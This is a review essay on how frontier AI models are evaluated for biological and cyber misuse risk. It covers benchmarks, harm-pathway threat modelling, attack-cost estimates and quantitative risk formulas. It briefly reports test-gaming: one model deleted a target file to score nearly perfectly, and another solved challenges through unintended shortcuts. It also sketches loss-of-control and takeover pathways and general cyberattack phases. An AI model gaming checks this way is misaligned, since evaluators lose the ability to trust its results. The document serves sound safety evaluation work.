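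Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, and that a change in technology or circumstances could suddenly make an unattractive one useful. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but argue that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. As a warning, they describe the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine learning system. The work that started this field has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a striking lack of documented cases of attackers using the field's more sophisticated methods to cause harm.

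### What did the test measure?

The gap between scores and risk is also the main theme of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review that draws on hundreds of papers. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) offers a simple way to think about that gap for individual tests. Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats each evaluation as an experiment and asks what it measured and what claims that measurement supports. For example, many people who cannot name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome, so a correct choice from the list is weaker evidence that someone knows geography than naming the capital unaided.

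Developers rely heavily on tests of this kind. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. Closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three sources of questions were especially common. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI also named WMDP and the virology test in its safety framework, along with another test of errors in protocols.

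Batalis's two questions could be applied to these tests, and to capture-the-flag tasks, as follows.

| Test | What a high score supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The model can pick correct answers about hazardous topics | Whether it can supply the knowledge when nobody offers a list |
| ProtocolQA | The model can spot errors that someone has inserted | Whether it can help a person whose experiment has failed |
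| Virology Capabilities Test | The model can answer hard practical questions | Whether a novice could carry out its advice |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | The model can solve self-contained security puzzles | Whether it could get through a defended network |

Ho and Berg found the virology test much more informative than the other two biology tests. Its questions require practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. ProtocolQA is a weaker test of danger because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its designers wanted to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. All three tests would sit in the same biology chapter, though they vary greatly in quality as proxies for danger. Moving ProtocolQA to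 a chapter on one stage of a harm pathway wouldn't make it a better proxy.

A weak proxy can still support a modest claim. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends question sets for early testing during development and for checking whether a model has changed since the last version, but warns that they may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. Ho and Berg think that the biology benchmarks, like other weak proxies, are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. But how reassuring a low score is depends on how hard the evaluators tried. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that attackers might build better tools around the model than the evaluators did.

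The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a way to make cheap benchmarks more trustworthy as proxies. Researchers run a large, expensive uplift study and record where participants fail and where the model helps them succeed. They match these moments to benchmarks that measure the same abilities, then rerun only the benchmarks when a new model comes out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports that researchers published two randomised trials in February 2026, so the material for a first attempt may exist. The benchmarks could still become poor proxies if people start using newer models differently.

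Even the expensive experiment would leave some doubt. Ho and Berg note that a study can underestimate uplift because its participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' views that biology itself adds to the doubt, because the data are uncertain, results vary between environments, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. These difficulties have little to do with how evaluators group their tests.

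Batalis says this is not a criticism of the evaluations themselves. A test can be well designed for a narrow purpose, and the mistake is to draw a broad conclusion from it.

### Stages without tests

Evaluators can also measure one part of an attack well and leave out others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared existing cyber evaluations with the phases of real attacks. They found that evaluators give a lot of attention to exploiting software flaws but do less research on how models could help attackers learn about a target, avoid detection or keep their access, even though models show significant potential in all three.

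*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these gaps. Most cyber benchmarks end when the model first gets into a system, so their scores don't measure whether it can stay there. An intruder can lose access as soon as the system restarts. Each of the paper's 203 main tasks begins after the break-in and tests whether the model can keep its access through such disruptions. With the same basic software around them, five models succeeded on between 27.6% and 42.4% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. On a subset of 128 tasks with security controls switched on, success rates were between 5.5% and 13.3%.

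Chen and colleagues also scored progress through six levels, and the biggest drop came between the first two, which a single pass or fail would have hidden. But CyberPersistBench is itself a skill test, not tied to any particular attacker or harm, so a cyber chapter can cover a missing stage if somebody notices the gap. Chen and colleagues drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which helped here because it treats keeping access as a separate goal.

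A list doesn't guarantee coverage, though. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also used ATT&CK to write their 100 requests, but three of the twelve categories in their table have none. They picked techniques for which they could write detailed questions and mark the answers automatically, and some stages depend too much on the particular target for that. Any evaluator with a limited budget will also be tempted to test what is easy to grade.

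Wider coverage can also mean fewer tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) observes that many benchmarks cover only part of the process from discovering a software flaw to repairing it. An earlier benchmark, BountyBench, covers the whole process but has only 40 tasks, because people had to prepare each one by hand.

In biology, the stages that evaluators leave out are often physical. Ho and Berg found that developers' evaluations barely tested hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. They did not conclude that the danger was small, since quite a few people already have access to laboratories. A pathway report would have a row for each of these stages, even if the row was empty, while a high average on biology questions does not show that anything is missing. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons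 Risk*, are more alarmed about current models than Ho and Berg, but they also want benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task. Testing the physical stages would still be slow and expensive.

Regrouping would help even less with harms that nobody has foreseen. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, on subjects such as bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. They judged that 170 tested only for known risks defined in advance, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. They treat the exact counts as indicative. Most of these benchmarks do not measure dangerous capabilities of the kind developers track, but a list of harm pathways could easily omit unforeseen harms too.

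### What an average can hide

Suppose a biology benchmark has ten subtests of equal weight. A model scores 90% on nine of them and 10% on the tenth, which tests the bottleneck in a harm pathway. Its average is 82%. The next model scores 60% on the tenth subtest and the same on the others, so its average is 87%. A model that had gained five points on every subtest would also average 87%, but it would still fail at the bottleneck most of the time.

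The obvious remedy is to publish the subtest scores, and several groups have proposed statistics to accompany them. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) introduces HARMONY, a measure that is high when a model performs about equally well across the parts of a benchmark. A low value is a sign that the average is unreliable. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the average of the worst one, three or five sub-scores alongside the overall mean, so that a severe failure is still visible when the other results are good.

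These statistics are useful for their intended purposes, but neither would help much in the example. The second model's scores are more even than the first's, so HARMONY would improve just as the bottleneck disappeared. If "worst" means most capable, the bottleneck subtest would still rank last of the ten, at 60%. Readers need some analysis of the pathway to know which subtest matters. A note in the biology chapter would be enough, without organizing the whole report by pathway.

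An average can also mix different kinds of questions. The research institute Ai2 gives the example of WildJailbreak, a benchmark that contains harmful requests and harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too often. The harmful requests are more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning, so a single score combines the two. In biosecurity, according to *BioTIER* (2026), most benchmarks do not separate catastrophic risks from ordinary research with possible misuses, or even from benign knowledge. *BioTIER* sorts the material by level of risk, which evaluators can do within a domain. Averaging scores across the stages of a harm pathway would cause the same problem, and the average would be especially misleading if every stage had to succeed.

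### Harms that cross domains

Phishing is hard to place in a list of domains. Rodriguez and colleagues include it among their typical cyberattacks, but it works by deceiving people. A persuasion team that measures changes in political opinion and a cyber team that measures how well a model finds software flaws could both do good work without testing phishing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses AI agents that coordinate several specialised biological tools to plan experiments, run automated equipment and improve designs. The Forum warns that such combinations may open new pathways to harm. An evaluator who tests an agent without these tools could give it a low biology score and miss what it can do with them.

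Of these faults, this one is the most closely tied to grouping by skill, because an evaluator who follows a pathway has to check what happens when a task moves from one skill to another. It is unclear how much danger evaluators have missed this way. The Forum describes the possibility but doesn't measure it. Domain teams can also run combined exercises, such as the simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2.

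### Saturation

Two of the three common biology tests that Ho and Berg described, WMDP and the collection that includes ProtocolQA, were largely saturated by June 2025. Cyber tests have had the same problem. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Constantin also quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

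Some questions can remain useful after a benchmark's average score has saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker candidates. Many of the biology tasks were no longer informative about the latest models, but some hard ones still were. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks. Evaluators could therefore drop the easy questions and keep the hard ones, again without changing how they group their tests.

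Pathway tests will also saturate as models improve, and what evaluators can conclude from that depends on how realistic the tests are. If novices working with a model nearly always complete a realistic version of a stage, that stage is probably no longer much of an obstacle, and evaluators can turn to the remaining stages. They would still need to find out whether anyone could do the work if the model had only answered every quiz question about the stage.

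## How is a harm pathway turned into tests?

To test a harm pathway, evaluators first have to decide which stages to test and which results should worry them. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for making these choices. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations, and take their examples from cybersecurity, but they believe the approach also suits other fields.

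### From a decision to a threshold

The procedure starts by identifying who will use the result. In the running example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker will have experts interpret the results, and cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one jurisdiction. These details rule out some scenarios, such as an attack on a nuclear plant if the jurisdiction has none.

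The next step is to choose the actor and the harm. Gekker and colleagues narrow the example to insiders, meaning developers who already work for an infrastructure operator. An insider can program and knows the target, so testing whether the model helps with basic programming or with researching the target from outside would waste time. Moving from one system to others inside the employer's network would still be difficult, so the evaluation tests whether the model helps with that.

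Most threat models involve several capabilities, and Gekker and colleagues advise testing the few that would make a critical difference. These are usually bottlenecks or the hardest parts of the work, but they also include capabilities that let an actor operate on a much larger scale. An evaluator who looked only for skills the actor lacks could miss capabilities that increase scale, because the actor may already be able to do the same work once.

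Finally, the evaluator sets a threshold. In the example, it is the ability to produce code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Any argument about where to set it should happen before the test, when nobody knows the result. For this reason, they mostly prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, so the test usually measures a skill even though the procedure starts from a harm.

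The 10% is only a working assumption, and the right figure would depend on how many times an attacker could try. With ten independent attempts, a 10% chance each time gives a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the first failure alerted defenders and prevented further attempts, the chance would stay at 10%.

Tests can be badly built even when the threat model is good. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that passed a security challenge by recalling the answer from its training data, without opening the file that contained it. Another model was supposed to produce output identical to a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. Internet access is a harder problem because real attackers have it, but a model that can search the web may look up a known flaw when the evaluator wants to test whether it can find a new one.

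To reduce these errors, Gekker and colleagues recommend giving credit for partial progress and including several overlapping tests of the same capability, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion. They base this advice on experience and say that experiments to validate it would be valuable future work.

The industry's guidance for cyber risks is similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its member companies set and assess cyber thresholds. The Forum advises companies to write scenarios that specify the actor, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact, and then to identify the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a significant advantage from it.

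### Two maps of a cyberattack

Dividing a pathway into stages is easier in computer security than in most fields, because defenders had already done it for their own purposes. The cyberattack chain, developed by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases:

1. reconnaissance
2. weaponization
3. delivery
4. exploitation
5. installation
6. command and control
7. actions on objectives

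The last phase is whatever the attacker set out to do, such as stealing data. The chain gives defenders shared terms for describing how far an attack has progressed and helps them decide where to interrupt it.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, is more detailed. The American non-profit MITRE compiles it from real incidents and arranges it by the immediate goal of each action, then by method. Defenders use it to describe how a particular group of attackers behaves and to check whether they would notice the same behaviour on their own networks.

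Evaluators can use the chain to quickly spot phases that have no tests. ATT&CK is more useful for deciding what the tests of a phase should include. Neither was designed to show which phases are hardest for an attacker or how much AI would help with them. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to answer those questions in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

### Pricing an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Some phases of an attack have required so much time or expertise that only well-resourced groups could attempt them. If AI greatly reduced the time and expertise needed, more people could carry out sophisticated attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking these costs the way statisticians track inflation, by pricing each phase of a representative "basket" of attacks and updating the basket as attackers change their methods.

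To choose attack types for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. Their examples include research on target organisations and help with writing scripts, so the figure is not a count of attacks carried out by AI. They also used incident records from CSIS and from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary. They then selected seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (both attacks on websites), and "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws not yet disclosed or fixed.

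The researchers first used Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of past attacks to draw up an initial list of bottlenecks. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks since 2010. These included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. The experts assumed that a median-skilled security expert at Google would do the work without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts gave estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. The other six had one expert's estimate, with anonymous feedback from a second expert.

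Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
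| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

On these figures, an attack has between two and three bottlenecks on average, partly because the 10% threshold is low. If all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The averages are also sensitive to single cases. Removing one, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, cuts the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

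The estimates do help set priorities. A model that made installation free would save about 3% of the cost of an average attack, while one that made weaponization free would save about 36%. But the estimates assume a skilled professional attacker. A novice might be unable to complete some phases at any price, so their bottleneck could be different. The experts' estimates are therefore better evidence of how much AI could save a competent team than of whether it would let a novice attack at all.

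### The 2025 result

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the bottlenecks with 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs. The challenges had never been public, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine. In others, it had to avoid detection or reach a goal in a simulated network.

The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, is now several generations old. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50:

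| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow basic instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model often made small errors in its commands, which were especially damaging in long tasks, or fell back on generic strategies and kept trying minor variations. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They thought AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

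The success rate was 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. These percentages fit 6 successes in 15 challenges, 3 in 10, 1 in 9 and 1 in 16, for a total of 11 in 50. If the challenges were divided this way, one more success in gathering information would have doubled the rate for that skill.

A skill report could have included the same four percentages, but the pathway analysis also gives a rough idea of how much each result would matter to an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues link staying hidden mainly to installation and to command and control, which together took less than 10% of the resources in the expert estimates. So the model's best result was in a skill that might save a professional attacker relatively little. That skill could still matter a great deal to an attacker who keeps getting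 caught, because the resources a phase takes do not show how often attacks fail there.

Rodriguez and colleagues intended the procedure to end with a "cost differential score" summarising how far a model could reduce an attacker's costs. It would draw on the model's speed and success rate, the skill its user needs, and how easily it could repeat a task against many targets. They published success rates and a heat map of potential savings, but not the score. Success rates alone don't measure savings, because an expert may gain little from a model that solves 40% of problems if checking its work takes as long as doing the job.

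The framework exposed gaps in other people's tests, but it was also incomplete. The heat map and the published list of bottlenecks both leave out cross-site scripting, one of the seven attack types.

Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that the framework covered every phase of the cyberattack chain. The pathway determined which challenges to include, but the challenges were separate. The model did not have to carry out one attack from start to finish, where mistakes in one phase would cause problems in the next.

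### Harder tests for later models

The separate challenges soon became easier for newer models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives results for an older set of 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and for a new set of 13. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The new challenges simulate whole multi-stage attacks and cover all seven attack types, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

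The older result put the model past Google's alert threshold, a warning that it may be approaching a Critical Capability Level. Google then used the new result to help conclude that the model had not reached that level. An evaluator with only the older set of tests would have seen a nearly perfect score on the hard tasks, but could not have told whether the model could combine those skills in one attack.

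The score of 11 out of 12 is not directly comparable with the 1 out of 12 in the earlier paper, because Google gave the newer models between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and let the models search the web. The jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro is a fairer measure of progress.

A score of zero out of 13 also leaves some doubt. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete one in five would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The score counts only complete attacks, so it does not distinguish a model that failed at once from one that got stuck just before the end. The partial credit that Gekker and colleagues recommend would help tell these apart. Continuous attacks on cyber ranges have since provided much more evidence of this kind.

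Like the previous model, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber but did not give attackers enough uplift to reach the critical level, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). This account relies on an excerpt quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' documents.

The November 2025 report also applied the procedure to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts wrote scenarios, divided them into stages, and summarised what someone could find out at each stage using only the internet. They then tried to get more than that from the model on behalf of a specified actor. Google found minimal uplift for actors with low to medium resources. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the benefit was largely time saved in gathering public information. Comparing the model with the internet shows how much it adds at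 each stage, but the result depends on experts guessing correctly what a less skilled person would ask and understand.

Google still presents the results by domain. The misuse assessment in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has one part on these weapons and another on cybersecurity. The weapons part covers threat modelling before capability levels, so the pathway analysis comes first even though the part is named after a field.

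### Pathways to other catastrophes

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to map pathways for six very different risks. Each map runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to its consequences. Chin also classified each risk as linear, where one thing leads to the next, or non-linear, where feedback and interactions between many parts can turn small disturbances into large ones.

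| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Type of pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | Linear |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive capabilities | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations | Linear |
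| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI builds weapons | Human extinction | Linear |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy | Non-linear |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Damage to the environment | Linear |
| Geopolitical conflict | International instability | Almost anything could set it off | War | Non-linear |

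The procedure from Gekker and colleagues fits the first two rows well because each involves an actor going through a sequence of stages, and the model's abilities affect whether the actor completes them. The fit still varies, since Chin notes that the harm from a cyberattack depends on its target. An evaluator who knows that a model can break into a network therefore doesn't know how much damage it would do.

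For sudden loss of control, the hazard is again a capability, but Chin had to take the pathway from a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who worry about this risk tend to see catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, so they put less effort into describing the steps. An evaluator could test some of the abilities involved, but would struggle to defend any one stage as the bottleneck, because a superintelligent system might find another route.

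Even when a harm pathway has a clear causal chain, evaluators can turn it into model tests only if the model's capabilities make a difference at one of the stages. The pathway for environmental harm is linear, but the relevant measurements are energy use and emissions, so there is no model capability to test.

Gradual loss of control is difficult for the opposite reason. The hazard is an AI system that is good at many things, which is what most developers are trying to build, and the harm comes from how a whole society uses it. Chin compares it with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to a large sale and to one another. American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered, all within half an hour. Testing each algorithm separately would probably not have predicted the crash. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests methods from systems engineering, which analyse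 how parts interact.

The procedure thus fits two of the six pathways without much adjustment. Developers already do most of their capability testing in these two fields, so the pathway method may help least where current evaluations are also weakest. Chin's maps are qualitative and include no estimate of how likely or severe each outcome is. Assigning probabilities to stages requires further assumptions.

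### Pathways nobody has thought of

The main objection to deriving tests from harm pathways is that people can only test the pathways they have imagined. Chin concedes that each map represents one scenario and that others may be plausible. Gekker and colleagues accept that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible. They recommend starting with the most important needs and revising the threat models and tests together.

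Revision works only if evaluators learn that they have missed something, ideally before any harm occurs. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) suggests looking for gaps by starting with a catastrophe and working out how AI might enable it, or by starting with what a model can do and asking where that could lead. The Forum thinks effective threat modelling usually combines the two. Some developers also study how people use their models after release and consult experts in fields they don't yet cover.

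Working forward from a capability restores the main advantage of grouping by skill, because a surprising result can prompt someone to look for a harm pathway. This answers the objection well, but it also means that a purely harm-first procedure would be incomplete.

Models can find unexpected routes within a single stage too. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hard challenges through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts decided that it could probably have solved them properly, and counted both. Shortcuts make a skill harder to measure, but a real attacker would gladly use one. Defining a stage by what the attacker must achieve lets evaluators count an unforeseen method as a warning, which they would miss if they tested only the method they expected.

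### The pull of past attacks

DeepMind's framework relies heavily on the historical record, which could bias its choice of pathways. One of its sources describes how known hacking groups used Gemini, so it leaves out unidentified groups and anything people did with other companies' models. The 13 attacks in the cost survey were chosen because they were, or could have been, extremely damaging, and enough was known about each for experts to reconstruct it. Attacks that failed early or were never discovered could have had different bottlenecks.

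AI could also make some attacks practical that are rare today because they take too much labour, and a basket based on how common attacks are would give these little weight. Rodriguez and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they also selected attack types by how much AI could help and plan to keep updating the basket. In the survey, they asked for the minimum resources that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the estimates wouldn't reproduce the original attackers' mistakes.

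These precautions seem reasonable, but the judgement about where AI could help still comes from experts who know today's attacks best. It would be useful to repeat the survey with experts from outside Google, or with estimates for a less skilled attacker. If the results showed the same bottlenecks, we would have more reason to trust the list.

The evidence on phishing gives the list some support. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise place the bottlenecks in reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery, although they expect AI to make the messages more convincing.

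Other fields have a shortage of incidents to draw on. Google describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first. For automated AI research, where there are no historical data, it does not calculate the effect on harm and sets its thresholds by overall judgement. A pathway evaluation in these fields may look as orderly as one in cybersecurity but have much less evidence behind its choice of stages.

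### What to publish

A detailed account of a harm pathway, with its bottlenecks marked, could help someone who wants to cause the harm. Test results could add to this risk by showing which stages a model can help with. Publishing a domain score reveals much less.

The risk is probably smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. The cyberattack chain and ATT&CK have been public for years, attackers already know the methods, and defenders need the information to act. Rodriguez and colleagues want their results to help defenders decide what to protect first, so they could not keep the whole analysis secret. They published the attack types, the cost estimates and a general list of bottlenecks, but kept the challenges private so that models could not learn the answers. This also limits what an attacker can learn from a test.

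Google's reports are less detailed on biological and other weapons. They explain that experts divide scenarios into stages, and they summarise the findings but do not set out the stages. Gekker and colleagues say that a set of tests can be public or private, and leave the choice to its designers. Developers can also share sensitive findings with one another through voluntary disclosure arrangements, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as one way they exchange information about extreme risks.

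When a developer withholds the stages of a harm pathway, readers cannot check its choice of tests, just as they cannot check unpublished threat models. Independent testers can check some of this in private. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside specialists ran their own scenario-based exercise on chemical and biological risks and reached much the same conclusion as Google. However, Google chose the specialists, and the public has only Google's summary of their findings.

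## Can results for separate stages be combined into an estimate of risk?

Testing a harm pathway one stage at a time produces several separate results, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know the overall risk. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published a method for combining these results into a single estimate of expected harm per year and tried it on cyberattacks.

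### The formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors for each scenario:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

This is the usual product of probability and damage, with more detail about where the probability comes from. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI might attract people who would otherwise never have tried, or let an existing group try more often.

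The chance of success depends on the stages. If an actor has to get through all *n* of them, it is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting through a stage for an actor who has already got through the earlier ones. To get the marginal risk, the analyst does the calculation with and without AI.

Suppose a pathway has four stages, and an AI model can add 0.3 to the chance of success at either the first or the last.

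| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.0486 |
| Help at stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.0729 |
| Help at stage 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.1944 |

The average rises by the same amount in both cases, but help at stage 1 makes success 1.5 times as likely, while help at stage 4 makes it four times as likely. In general, adding δ to a stage with chance p multiplies the overall chance of success by 1 + δ/p, so the same help raises that chance most where p is smallest. With 20 actors, five attempts each per year and $1 million of damage per success, expected annual harm would rise from $4.86 million to $7.29 million with help at stage 1 and to $19.44 million with help at stage 4.

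These figures apply to only one kind of actor. If a group already had a 0.9 chance of succeeding at stage 4, perfect help there could increase its chance of success by at most a ninth.

### Where the numbers come from

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to estimate. Murray and colleagues give example types of attacker, target and attack that would combine into 560 scenarios, so they keep a small set of plausible ones, most of which have precedents. They then estimate each factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, case studies and published statistics, and ask a specialist to check the result.

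They also tested whether such a check would catch mistakes. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and a field with a fair amount of data.

Estimating the effect of AI is harder because there are almost no records of how often attackers succeed at a given stage with a given AI model. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmark results as indirect evidence. They ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can solve, meaning that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones. The experts then estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker with full access to that model would be to complete the stage, and they repeat the estimate for about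 five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers form a curve, which an analyst can use to estimate the probability for a new model from its benchmark score without consulting the experts again.

SaferAI questions experts using a version of the Delphi method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The anonymity keeps forceful personalities from dominating. SaferAI's version adds a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

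A computer simulation then calculates how this uncertainty affects the total. It turns each expert's answers into probability distributions, then repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values together. All the values in one draw come from the same expert. The resulting range of totals can support a statement such as "there is an X% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $Y". The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage, and the damage in actual years could vary much more.

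### Nine cyber scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK and left out any whose failure would not clearly stop the attack.

They reviewed more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Most of the other benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model grade the answers.

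The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, in which a group of about ten criminals attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, and then revise them.

Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

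The simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario so that their estimates could be compared with the human experts'. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

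In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Constantin's report that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark suggests that real AI is now close to that level.

Of the four factors, the largest contributor to the increase was the number of actors in some cyber scenarios, the chance of success in others and the damage in others, but never the number of attempts per actor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would raise the risk of detection and that attackers might lack the infrastructure to make them. Murray and colleagues calculated each factor's share of the increase using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the four-stage example, help at both stages would raise the chance of success sixfold, and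 stage 4's share would be ln 4 / ln 6, or 77%.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is hard with a phrase like "significant uplift".

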